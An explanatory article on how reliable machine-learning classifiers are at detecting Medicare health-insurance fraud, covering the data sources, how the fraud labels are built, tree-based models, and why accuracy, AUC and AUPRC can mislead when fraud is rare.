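# How reliable are machine-learning fraud classifiers on health-insurance claims, and why near-perfect validation scores can mislead

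## Claims data, fraud labels and tree-based classifiers

Health-insurance fraud classifiers are programs that sort medical bills, or the people and firms that send them, into probably fraudulent and probably legitimate. They learn from past cases that are already labelled. Insurers and public programmes receive far more bills than investigators could read, so even a rough ranking of where to look first is useful. Al-Ansary (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in health insurance fraud detection*, reviewed 33 studies and found that machine learning was the most common approach. Decision trees and random forests are among the standard machine-learning methods.

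Some published studies report that fraud classifiers get almost every case right on data held back from training. This score measures how closely the predictions match the recorded labels in that data. How useful the score is to an insurer trying to catch fraud depends on where the labels came from and how the researchers split the data.

### How a provider bills Medicare

Most of the public research draws on Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it. Traditional Medicare is fee-for-service, meaning it pays for each item or service separately. Its Part A covers hospitals and nursing facilities, and its Part B covers doctors' services and outpatient care. Many beneficiaries instead join Medicare Advantage, in which CMS pays a private insurer a monthly sum for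 each member. Part D covers prescription drugs.

In this field, a provider is anyone who bills the insurer, such as a doctor, hospital, laboratory or wheelchair supplier. Providers need a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that researchers use to match records from different files. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on Medicare. According to its *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a provider must also enrol and disclose any felony convictions, licence suspensions or earlier loss of billing rights.

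A claim is a bill that a provider sends for one patient's care. It identifies the patient and the provider, gives the dates of care, and uses standard codes to describe the service and the reason for it. Short modifiers add detail, such as whether a surgeon operated on the right or left side. The doctor's notes stay in the provider's files.

Sixteen private contractors process Medicare's fee-for-service claims. In fiscal year 2023 they handled more than 1.1 billion claims and paid about $431.5 billion. By law, a contractor has 30 days to pay a "clean" claim, meaning one that complies with Medicare's rules and needs no further inquiry, before it owes interest. Software does nearly all the checking, first for missing fields, then for duplicates of earlier claims, then for conflicts with payment and coverage rules. The last stage uses more than 4.5 million coding checks. For example, one stops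 a provider from billing a heart rhythm strip alongside the full electrocardiogram that already includes it, and another would catch a claim for trimming 13 toenails.

These checks compare a claim with rules and with other claims, but not with what happened in the consulting room, so a claim for an invented visit can pass if it is coded correctly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Medicare* (2026) that reviewers can identify many improper or fraudulent claims only by reading the medical records. Reviewers generally read the records for less than 1% of claims. A classifier trained on claims data has the same limitation as the payment software, since its inputs are codes, counts and dollar amounts.

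### The main kinds of fraud

The simplest kind of fraud is billing for services or supplies that were never provided. GAO cites a home health company that billed Medicare $2.8 million in two months for services it never provided and sent the money abroad. Fifteen suppliers allegedly tried to bill more than $4 billion in 2023 and 2024 for urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS says it stopped over 99% of those payments. Schemes like these show up in the data because a supplier's billing jumps within weeks.

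Upcoding, in which a provider treats the patient but bills for a more expensive service, is harder to see. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar (2023), in *Data-Centric AI for Healthcare Fraud Detection*, give the example of providers who ran quick drive-through COVID-19 tests and billed Medicare for office visits. Each such claim looks exactly like an honest claim for an office visit, so any sign of fraud lies in the provider's overall billing, such as an unusually large share of expensive codes compared with others in the same specialty.

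Another kind of fraud is billing for care that the patient received but did not need. According to the Department of Justice, an Arizona couple took in more than $600 million from public and private payers for skin substitutes, some of which were applied to wounds that had already healed. The product was real and the procedure happened, but the claims for those wounds were false because the wounds had healed, which a procedure code does not record. Kickbacks, meaning payments to doctors, patients or recruiters for taking part, can accompany any of these schemes.

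### Fraud and improper payment

GAO defines fraud as obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, and says that a court or similar body determines whether an act is fraud. Improper payments are a much broader category. They include any payment that Medicare should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, even an underpayment. CMS also counts payments with too little documentation to show whether they were proper.

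The Department of Health and Human Services put Medicare's improper payments for fiscal year 2025 at $56.7 billion. MedPAC breaks the total down as follows.

| Part of Medicare | Improper payments | Share of payments | What CMS checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | $28.8 billion | 6.55% | A random sample of about 37,500 claims |
| Medicare Advantage | $23.7 billion | 6.1% | Diagnosis codes for a sample of 930 members |
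| Part D | $4.2 billion | 4.0% | Prescription drug records |

CMS warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that the measurement "is not a measure of fraud", although news reports and research papers sometimes treat such totals as the cost of fraud. Insufficient or missing documentation accounts for 68% of the fee-for-service total, and that share includes payments to doctors who treated patients properly but cannot produce adequate notes. The measurement can also miss fraud. GAO describes a Texas doctor who signed thousands of false records and orders for braces and genetic tests, and a reviewer who checks only whether the paperwork supports the claim could approve claims backed by such records. So although every fraudulent payment is improper by definition, the measured rate is not a safe upper limit on fraud.

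GAO wrote in March 2026 that there are "no reliable estimates of fraud in Medicare", and that it was still studying whether such an estimate is feasible. GAO's *Medicare*, published that November, found that the process CMS uses to manage fraud risks in the fee-for-service programme, which spent nearly $481 billion in 2025, does not assess how likely each risk is or how much harm it could do. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* repeats an estimate that fraud loses $233 billion to $521 billion each year across the whole federal government.

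Research papers tend to open with a firmer figure. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar cite an FBI estimate that fraud makes up as much as 10% of Medicare billings. Given what the auditors say, that number is best read as a guess about scale. Without a measured fraud rate, nobody can check whether a classifier flags roughly the right number of cases.

### Two public data sources

No public file of Medicare claims labels which ones were fraudulent. In *Detecting Medicare Fraud*, Rivas Matta (2025) surveyed how researchers work around this and found two main methods.

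The first joins two official sources. Every year CMS publishes summaries of what each provider billed. The Part B files for 2013 to 2019 contain about 67 million rows, and each row covers one provider, one procedure code, one place of service and one year. Individual bills and patients do not appear. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar show five rows for one anaesthesiologist, who performed 15, 88, 11, 65 and 95 services under five codes. They then combine all of a provider's rows for a year into one record by replacing each numeric column with six summary statistics, so five columns become 30. For this doctor's service counts, the minimum is 11, the maximum 95, the median 65, the mean 54.8 and the sum 274, and the sixth statistic is the standard deviation. The combined record omits the procedure codes, so it shows how much the doctor billed and how unevenly, but not for which procedures.

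The labels come from the List of Excluded Individuals and Entities (LEIE), the government's list of those barred from federal health programmes. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar select seven legal grounds for exclusion that they take to indicate fraud, then match the excluded providers to the billing data by National Provider Identifier (NPI). They label a matched provider's records as fraudulent for all years before the one in which the exclusion ends. Several sources of error affect these labels, including that they cover years before the exclusion began, when the provider may have billed honestly.

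The resulting Part B dataset has 8,669,497 provider-year records, so a provider who billed in all seven years appears seven times. Of these records, 3,954 carry the fraud label. The share labelled fraudulent, called the prevalence, is 0.0456%, or about one record in 2,200. The equivalent datasets for Part D and medical equipment have prevalences of 0.0649% and 0.0880%.

The second route is to download a ready-made data set, "Healthcare Provider Fraud Detection Analysis", from Kaggle, a website where people share data sets and run modelling competitions. It has four tables: inpatient claims, outpatient claims, beneficiaries, and a list of providers with a yes-or-no fraud flag. Researchers stack the two claims tables, attach each patient's details, and then look up each claim's provider in the list. This gives roughly 557,000 claims, each linked to a patient, a detail the CMS summaries lack.

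The fraud flag, however, applies to providers rather than individual claims. When researchers copy it onto claims, a flagged hospital with 1,000 claims contributes 1,000 "fraudulent" ones, whether or not each claim was fraudulent. About 38% of the claims end up flagged. Copying the flag also creates a form of leakage, because a classifier can score well by recognising providers.

Rivas Matta calls the source of the Kaggle set "unclear", which leaves open who flagged the providers and on what evidence. CMS publishes claim-level files of known origin, and Hamid, Khalique and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare insurance fraud detection using data mining*, used one set covering 2008 to 2010. But those files are synthetic, and the team searched them for unusual combinations of patient, service and doctor without using fraud labels. Rivas Matta judges using CMS data with the LEIE more reliable and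 more realistic, though it takes much more preparation. That seems right about the data's provenance, but knowing where the LEIE labels come from does not make them accurate.

Fraud labels are more than 800 times as common in the Kaggle claims as in the Part B records. Both rates result from how the data sets were built, and neither estimates how common fraud is in Medicare.

### Decision trees and random forests

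A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features, the columns of the data. One test might be whether a provider performed more than 20 services per patient. During training, an algorithm chooses each test by trying many features and cut-off values and keeping the combination that best separates the two classes.

"Best" needs a measure, and a common one is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share p of the cases is fraudulent, it equals

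G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Gini impurity is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is zero when all the cases are in the same class and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two classes are equal in number.

A set of ten provider records, four fraudulent and six legitimate, has an impurity of 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48. If the test "more than 20 services per patient" splits them into a group of four with three fraudulent records and a group of six with one, the groups have impurities of 1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.375 and about 0.278. Weighting each by its share of the records gives 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 ≈ 0.317, so the split reduces impurity by about 0.163. If a second test, on the average charge, produces two groups of five with two fraudulent records in each, both groups still have an impurity of 0.48. The second test doesn't reduce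 impurity, so the algorithm chooses the first.

It then repeats the search inside each new group until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a limit the researcher set. The final groups are called leaves. The tree sorts a new provider into one leaf, and the provider's score is the share of training cases there that were fraudulent. If the tree above stopped after a single split, a provider with 25 services per patient would score 0.75.

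Single trees are easy to read but unstable, because changing a few training records can change the first split and everything below it. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees, often 100 or more. Two random steps make the trees differ. First, each tree trains on its own sample of the cases, drawn with replacement until the sample is as large as the original data. On average, the sample contains about 63% of the distinct cases, some of them several times. Second, the algorithm can choose from only a small random subset of the features at each split. A typical subset size is the square root of the number of features, rounded down, which would be five for the 33 features of the Part B set.

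The reason for the second step shows up in a little algebra. Suppose each tree's score for a given provider varies from one training sample to the next with variance σ², and any two trees have correlation ρ. The average of B trees then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With 100 trees and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the variance is about 0.307σ², and even a million trees could not bring it below 0.3σ². Restricting the features makes the trees less alike, which lowers ρ and therefore this minimum. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the trees share, such as one they learn from honest providers mislabeled as fraudulent.

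Forests of decision trees are hard to interpret. Rivas Matta notes that inspecting the individual branches of one 100-tree forest built on Medicare data would not explain why a provider received its classification. That may be awkward for an investigator who has to justify an audit.

### Training, validation and overfitting

A tree with no depth limit can keep splitting until each leaf contains training cases with only one label, and so classify the training data perfectly, provided no two cases with identical features have different labels. Some of its splits will reflect real habits of fraudulent providers, but others will only pick out one clinic by, say, an average charge between $87.10 and $87.20. Overfitting means learning such details, which do not hold for new cases.

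Johnson and Khoshgoftaar limit their random forest to a depth of 16. A tree of that depth can still have up to 65,536 leaves, and their Part B data contain only 3,954 fraudulent records, so the model could in principle memorise a great deal.

Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training data. Researchers use validation data, which they hold back from training, to compare models and choose settings such as tree depth. They leave the test data untouched until those choices are final. They need this third set because choosing settings also fits the model to the validation data, so the best validation score from 50 settings is partly due to luck. Many papers have no test set and report a validation score as their headline result.

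Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce cases. In fivefold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into five parts, trains the model on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar did this six times with new splits, giving 30 results for each model and data set. Each fifth of their Part B data holds only about 790 fraudulent records, so a single split could mislead by chance. The spread across the 30 results gives some idea of how much.

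Repeating the validation does not correct a flaw in how the researcher splits the data. A validation score estimates performance on new cases only if the held-back cases are new to the model, and randomly splitting provider-years or copied claims can put the same provider in both the training and validation sets.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose a random forest scores 1,000 held-out provider records, of which 100 are labeled as fraud.

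| | Labelled fraudulent | Labelled legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, (70 + 855) / 1,000 = 92.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, 70 / 115 = 60.9%. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of fraudulent cases that the classifier flags, 70 / 100 = 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags, 45 / 900 = 5%.

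Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 45 records. The false-positive rate is the chance that an honest provider will be flagged, so it matters to honest providers. The head of an audit team needs to know precision, because it determines how many of the team's 115 investigations will find no fraud, here nearly four in ten. All four measures depend on the labels being correct. If some of those 45 providers committed fraud that was never caught, the table counts those correct flags as errors.

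The counts also depend on a cut-off. A forest gives each record a score between 0 and 1, and records that score above the cut-off are flagged. One half is a common default. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar instead use the prevalence of fraud, so in their Part B data a score above roughly 0.0005 is enough. Raising the cut-off generally raises precision and lowers recall. Suppose a stricter cut-off in the example flags only 60 records, 50 of them fraudulent. Precision rises to 83.3%, recall falls to 50% and the false-positive rate falls to 1.1%. Accuracy rises to 94.0%, even though the classifier now misses 20 more fraudulent records.

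## How the rarity of fraud affects accuracy, precision and AUC

A program that labels every record in the Part B data legitimate would correctly classify 8,665,543 of the 8,669,497 records. Its accuracy would be 99.95%, but it would find none of the 3,954 records labelled fraudulent. When one class is rare, a classifier can have almost perfect accuracy without detecting any cases of it, which is known as the accuracy paradox.

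A classifier that detects fraud may even have lower accuracy than a program that finds none. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's best Part B model uses XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On providers it has not seen, the model flags 84.84% of the fraudulent records and leaves 95.72% of the legitimate ones unflagged (the true-negative rate, or one minus the false-positive rate). These rates give an accuracy of about 95.7%, more than four percentage points below that of the program that finds no fraud.

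Compared with flagging nothing, each true flag adds one right answer and each false flag removes one. A classifier is therefore more accurate than flagging nothing only if more than half of its flags are true, meaning its precision is above 50%. In the earlier 1,000-record example, the forest made 70 true flags and 45 false ones, so its accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 90% for flagging nothing. But fraud made up a tenth of the records in that example, and it is far rarer in the Part B data.

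Accuracy is still one of the most common measures in the field. Of the 33 studies Al-Ansary reviewed, 17 reported it, with values from 75% to 99.4%. Al-Ansary warns that accuracy gives an incomplete picture when fraud is rare. It means little unless readers also know how common fraud is in the data used for scoring. An accuracy of 98% is impressive if half the cases are fraudulent, but if only 1% are, a classifier that flags nothing would be 99% accurate.

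### Precision and prevalence

Precision also depends on prevalence, and a short derivation gives the exact relation. Suppose a classifier scores N cases, of which a share p is fraudulent. It has recall R and false-positive rate F. There are pN fraudulent cases, so it raises pRN true flags. There are (1 − p)N legitimate cases, so it raises (1 − p)FN false flags. Divide the true flags by all flags, and N cancels:

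precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Recall is calculated only from fraudulent claims and the false-positive rate only from legitimate ones, so neither has to change when fraud becomes rarer or more common. Precision is calculated from flagged claims of both kinds, so it does change.

Johnson and Khoshgoftaar do not report precision for their Part B model, but the formula gives it from the rates they publish. With R = 0.8484, F = 1 − 0.9572 = 0.0428 and p = 0.000456, the calculation runs as follows:

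- True flags: 0.8484 × 3,954 ≈ 3,350
- False flags: 0.0428 × 8,665,543 ≈ 371,000
- Precision: 3,350 / 374,000 ≈ 0.9%

About one flagged record in 112 has a fraud label, nearly 20 times the rate of about one in 2,200 among all records. The model flags 4.3% of records, and these contain 85% of the labelled fraud. This makes it useful as a first filter, but the flagged records are a poor list of suspects, since an insurer that investigated all of them would find no matching exclusion for more than 99%.

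Precision here means agreement with the LEIE, so some of the 371,000 apparent false flags may be fraud that nobody has caught. Each flag is also for one provider in one year, so the flags cover fewer than 371,000 different providers. The cut-off is also very low. An audit team would start with the highest scores, where precision may be much better.

The same calculation works for the other two data sets. Adding extra features removed about a million records from the Part D set, so its fraud prevalence is slightly higher here than in the version described earlier.

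| Data set | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part B | 0.0456% | 84.8% | 4.3% | 3,350 | 371,000 | 0.9% |
| Part D | 0.0692% | 86.2% | 3.2% | 3,190 | 172,000 | 1.8% |
| Medical equipment | 0.0880% | 85.5% | 3.1% | 1,550 | 64,300 | 2.3% |

Recall is nearly the same across the three, but precision on medical equipment is more than two and a half times that on Part B. Most of the difference comes from the prevalence of fraud, which is nearly twice as high for medical equipment, and the rest comes from a lower false-positive rate.

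Dividing the share of flags that are true by the share that are false gives a version of the formula that is easier to do in one's head:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × R / F

The left side is the odds that a flagged case is fraudulent, and p / (1 − p) is the odds before the flag. A flag multiplies the odds by R / F, which is about 19.8 for the Part B model. That turns a moderate suspicion into a strong one, but it raises odds of 1 to 2,200 to only about 1 to 111.

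The next table keeps the Part B model's recall and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 0.05 |
| 38%, as in the Kaggle claims | 92.4% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 68.8% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 16.7% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 50 |
| 0.0456%, as in Part B | 0.9% | 111 |

A researcher who tested this model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate records could correctly report a precision of 95%, but its precision on the full Part B file would be 0.9%. When fewer than about 4.8% of records are fraudulent, most of the model's flags are wrong.

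Assuming that R and F stay fixed is reasonable when two data sets differ only in how many legitimate records were sampled. It is much less safe when the cases themselves differ, as they would between Medicare's provider summaries and the Kaggle claims, so the 38% row illustrates the arithmetic and is not a prediction of how the model would do on Kaggle.

The formula also shows that when fraud is this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, so a developer can improve precision mainly by lowering that rate. If the Part B model caught every fraudulent record and kept its false-positive rate, precision would rise only from 0.90% to 1.05%. To reach 50% precision at its present recall, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 4.28% to about 0.039%, or one legitimate record in 2,600.

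### How the two curves are built

All of these figures are calculated at a single cut-off. Two common measures, AUC and AUPRC, summarise a classifier over every possible cut-off, and both are based on ranking the cases from highest score to lowest.

Suppose a classifier ranks ten records by how likely they are to be fraudulent, and the only two fraudulent ones come second and fourth. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off drops to flag one more record at a time. Each of the eight legitimate records moves the curve right by 1/8, and each of the two fraudulent ones moves it up by 1/2. The curve therefore goes right by 1/8, up by 1/2, right by 1/8, up by 1/2, and then right by 6/8 along the top. The area under it, the AUC, is 1/8 × 1/2 + 6/8 × 1 = 0.8125.

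The AUC is also the chance that a random fraudulent record scores higher than a random legitimate one. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one fraudulent and one legitimate record. One fraudulent record has one legitimate record above it and the other has two, so 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, which again gives 0.8125. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

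The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same steps. A common estimate of the area under it (AUPRC) is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each fraudulent record. Here the fraudulent records rank second and fourth. One of the first two flags is correct, as are two of the first four, so precision is 0.5 at both ranks and the estimated AUPRC is 0.5.

If each legitimate record is replaced by 100 records with almost the same score, the ranking becomes 100 legitimate records, a fraudulent one, 100 more legitimate ones, the other fraudulent one, and 600 legitimate ones. The curve of recall against the false-positive rate keeps the same shape, because each block of 100 is still one eighth of the legitimate class, and the AUC is still 0.8125. But precision falls to 1/101 at the first fraudulent record and 2/202 at the second, so the AUPRC drops from 0.5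 to about 0.01.

*Evaluating classifier performance with highly imbalanced Big Data* (Hancock, Khoshgoftaar and Johnson, 2023) makes the same point with a larger hypothetical data set of 2,000 fraudulent and two million legitimate cases. The classifier finds 1,800 of the fraudulent cases. If its false flags double from 2,000 to 4,000, precision falls from 0.47 to 0.31, but the false-positive rate rises only from 0.001 to 0.002, a change too small to see on a plot.

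The Part B model has an AUC of 0.9536, which means that a fraudulent record ranks above 95.36% of legitimate records on average. The other 4.64% rank above it, and in a file of this size that is about 402,000 records, roughly 100 times the total number of fraudulent ones. Even with an AUC of 0.99, about 87,000 legitimate records would rank above a fraudulent one on average.

Those are averages, and very different rankings can have the same average. Suppose nine tenths of the fraudulent Part B records rank at the very top and the rest are scattered at random. The AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the AUPRC is at least 0.90. If instead every fraudulent record ranks just below the top 5% of legitimate ones, the AUC is still 0.95, but precision never reaches 1% at any cut-off. The first classifier would be very useful to auditors, but with the second they would have to check more than 400,000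 legitimate records before reaching the first fraudulent one.

An AUPRC should be reported with its baseline, the score expected from a random classifier. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models*, a study of breast cancer images, points out that this baseline equals the prevalence. The prevalence is 0.0005 in Part B and 0.38 in the Kaggle claims, so an AUPRC of 0.40 would be remarkable on Part B but close to guessing on the Kaggle claims. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart-rhythm disorder, notes that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any prevalence, but that scores from data sets with different prevalences are not comparable.

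AUC does allow such comparisons, within limits, though critics sometimes overlook this. Branting and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.96 on a sample that combined 12,000 fraudulent providers with 12,000 randomly chosen others. In *Medicare fraud detection using neural networks*, Johnson and Khoshgoftaar (2019) call this score misleading because the balanced sample does not resemble the real population. Balance by itself should not inflate an AUC, however. If the 12,000 legitimate providers are a fair sample, the classifier will rank them above fraudulent ones about as often as it would for all legitimate providers. But precision would be far higher in the balanced sample than in the real population, where fraud is rare.

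### Both measures on the same Medicare data

Few studies of insurance fraud report both AUC and AUPRC. Al-Ansary counted 13 that gave AUC and three that gave AUPRC. Hancock and colleagues reported both for five classifiers on three Medicare files, repeating fivefold cross-validation ten times. They did not combine each provider's rows into one record for the year, so their Part B file has about 68 million rows (0.19% labelled fraudulent) and their Part D file has about 174 million (0.39%). The results below are for classifiers trained on data with the original mix of classes.

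| Classifier | Part B AUC | Part B AUPRC | Part D AUC | Part D AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.886 | 0.068 | 0.761 | 0.023 |
| CatBoost | 0.897 | 0.136 | 0.748 | 0.027 |
| Random forest | 0.989 | 0.905 | 0.970 | 0.710 |
| XGBoost | 0.994 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.761 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.933 |

LightGBM and CatBoost, like XGBoost, build their trees in sequence. Extremely randomised trees are a variant of the random forest that picks cut-off values at random. CatBoost's AUC of nearly 0.90 on Part B would count as a good result in many papers. Its AUPRC is only 0.136, although that is still about 70 times the baseline. Hancock and colleagues were surprised enough by the low scores to write a second, independent program, which gave almost the same numbers.

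In the Part D columns, the best model depends on the measure. XGBoost and the random forest both have a slightly higher AUC than extremely randomised trees, but a far lower AUPRC. A researcher choosing by AUC would pick XGBoost, gaining 0.005 in AUC but losing 0.17 in AUPRC. Resampling can widen the gap between the measures even further. When Hancock and colleagues trained XGBoost on equal numbers of each class from Part B, its AUC fell only to 0.986, while its AUPRC dropped sharply to 0.156.

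Hancock and colleagues conclude that AUPRC is the better measure for data like these. Their figures support the narrower point that AUC can hide large differences near the top of a ranking. But the high values in the table deserve some suspicion. An AUPRC of 0.95 implies that most fraudulent rows can be found with hardly any false flags, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.9% precision of the Part B model that Johnson and Khoshgoftaar tested on unseen providers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the units and cut-offs differ. However, Hancock and colleagues describe ordinary cross-validation and mention no step to keep each provider's rows in the same fold, and a model that recognises a provider from other rows will score well on either measure.

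### The dispute over AUPRC

The advice to prefer precision-recall curves for rare classes is older than this work. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated classifiers of five quality levels, from random to perfect, on balanced and imbalanced data, and found the precision-recall plot more informative when the data were imbalanced. The advice then spread widely, often as the stronger claim that AUPRC is the better score whenever one class is rare.

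McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the stronger form is wrong (AUROC is another name for the AUC). They begin by writing both areas in terms of the same quantity. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen fraudulent case, F(t) the false-positive rate with the cut-off at t, and Q(t) the share of all cases that score above t. Then, averaging over the fraudulent cases,

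AUC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F(t) / Q(t)

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − p, the only difference is the division by Q(t). Q(t) is tiny near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false positives there much more weight, whereas AUC weights all false positives equally.

In the ten-record example, the fraudulent records rank second and fourth. A developer could correct either of two mistakes by swapping a fraudulent record with the legitimate one just above it. Either swap puts one more of the 16 pairs in order and raises the AUC from 0.8125 to 0.875. The swap at the top raises the AUPRC from 0.5 to 0.75, whereas the lower one raises it only to 0.58. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, the AUC gives equal weight to such corrections wherever they occur, while the AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top. They conclude that class imbalance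 alone does not determine the choice between the measures, which should depend on which mistakes are harmful.

They also identify a drawback of emphasising the highest scores. If one group has a much higher prevalence than another, its members will tend to get the high scores, so choosing models by AUPRC favours improvements within that group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, the researchers repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking most improved the chosen measure. Both groups improved together when that measure was AUC. With AUPRC, the high-prevalence group gained much more, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the ranking within the other group got worse. On four real data sets the effect was mild. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew as the gap widened.

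For fraud detection, the groups could be medical specialties. A model chosen by AUPRC might become very good at ranking suppliers in a specialty with many exclusions but stay poor in one with few. A specialty may have few exclusions because less fraud occurs there or because investigators have seldom looked. McDermott and colleagues did not test fraud data, so this remains a risk to check for.

Their review of the literature helps explain why the stronger claim is so common. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

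Other researchers have since argued for both sides. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, use a simulation and a real case to argue that criticism of ROC curves rests on a misinterpretation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends the AUC and calls AUPRC "inadvisable", arguing that it violates principles of decision analysis. To judge practical value, it favours net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives according to the decision at hand.

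Papers from 2026 still give the older advice. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that the AUC can mislead under severe imbalance, because even a large number of false positives may be a small share of the legitimate class. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUC because its method has to limit the share of detections that are false, and a low false-positive rate does not guarantee that. The heart-rhythm study used average precision to choose its models and also reported the AUC.

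The two sides agree on the arithmetic, and much of their disagreement comes from not separating two tasks, comparing models and judging whether a model's flags are worth acting on. McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with the first. They accept that a misleadingly high AUC can be a real problem for communication, but they consider it irrelevant to deciding which of two models is better. Someone reading a fraud paper for the second purpose does face that communication problem, and McDermott and colleagues' proofs do not show that an AUC of 0.95 is good evidence of high precision.

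McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing between models by AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a drug company picks a few molecules for expensive tests. Fraud audits are similar when they are expensive and auditors are few. Hancock and colleagues make a related point when they write that numerous accusations against innocent providers would do more harm than good. This concern about false positives would apply even if fraud were common. But audits also have to be fair across specialties and regions, and McDermott and colleagues advise using the AUC when fairness matters. A researcher could reasonably report both metrics and calculate each separately by specialty.

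### Which measure answers which question

Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, propose replacing the AUC with the correlation between predicted and recorded labels at a single cut-off. This coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. The published rates for the Part B model imply a coefficient of about 0.08. That is a useful check on an AUC of 0.95, although it applies only to the very low cut-off that Johnson and Khoshgoftaar used.

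The table matches each measure to the question it answers, with the Part B model's value where the published figures allow one.

| Question | Measure | Changes with prevalence? | Part B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of all records does it get right? | Accuracy | Yes | 95.7% |
| What share of labelled fraud does it catch? | Recall | No | 84.8% |
| How likely is a legitimate record to be flagged? | False-positive rate | No | 4.3% |
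| How likely is a flag to be right? | Precision | Yes | 0.9% |
| How often does a fraudulent record outrank a legitimate one? | AUC | No | 0.954 |
| How precise are the flags, averaged over levels of recall? | AUPRC | Yes | Not published |

"No" in the third column assumes, as before, that the cases within each class stay similar.

An insurer's fraud prevalence will rarely match that of a published data set, so the most useful results are recall and the false-positive rate at a stated cut-off. An insurer can use those two numbers to calculate precision at its own prevalence, which it can't do from AUC or AUPRC alone. It still needs a figure for that prevalence, and nobody has measured it for Medicare. If the Part B model's recall and false-positive rate held for all fraud, about one flag in 50 would be correct at a true prevalence of 0.1%, and about one in six at 1%.

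## What the fraud labels record, and their errors

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the LEIE so that federal health programmes know whom they may not pay. A proposed rule in the Federal Register describes the aim of exclusion as protecting the programmes and their patients from "untrustworthy individuals and entities", and a provider can be untrustworthy for reasons other than fraud. The Part B model's precision of 0.9% therefore can't be read as the chance that a flagged provider committed fraud, because that would require the list to name every fraudulent provider and nobody else.

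### From exclusion to fraud label

HHS OIG's *Background Information & Exclusion Authorities* lists more than 20 legal grounds for exclusion. Exclusion is mandatory on some grounds, such as a conviction for Medicare fraud, and at the office's discretion on others, such as kickbacks or defaulting on a student loan. The table shows the seven grounds that Johnson and Khoshgoftaar count as fraud and four that they leave out.

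| Legal ground | Minimum exclusion | Counted as fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for a crime related to Medicare or a state health programme | 5 years | Yes |
| Conviction for patient abuse or neglect | 5 years | Yes |
| Felony conviction for other health-care fraud | 5 years | Yes |
| Second conviction for a mandatory-exclusion offence | 10 years | Yes |
| Third or later conviction for such an offence | Permanent | Yes |
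| Loss, suspension or surrender of a licence | Set by the state licensing authority | Yes |
| Fraud, kickbacks and other prohibited activities | None | Yes |
| Felony conviction involving controlled substances | 5 years | No |
| Misdemeanour conviction for health-care fraud | 3 years | No |
| Excessive charges or unnecessary services | 1 year | No |
| Default on a health education loan | Until resolved | No |

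Two of the seven grounds need not involve false billing. A surgeon who loses a licence for incompetence may have billed correctly for every operation, and a nurse's assault on a patient leaves no trace in claims data. A misdemeanour conviction for health-care fraud does not lead to a fraud label, and neither does an exclusion for unnecessary services, although both are closer to what a billing classifier is supposed to find. The choice of grounds therefore creates both false positives and false negatives in the labels. Estimating how many would require a breakdown of the labels by ground.

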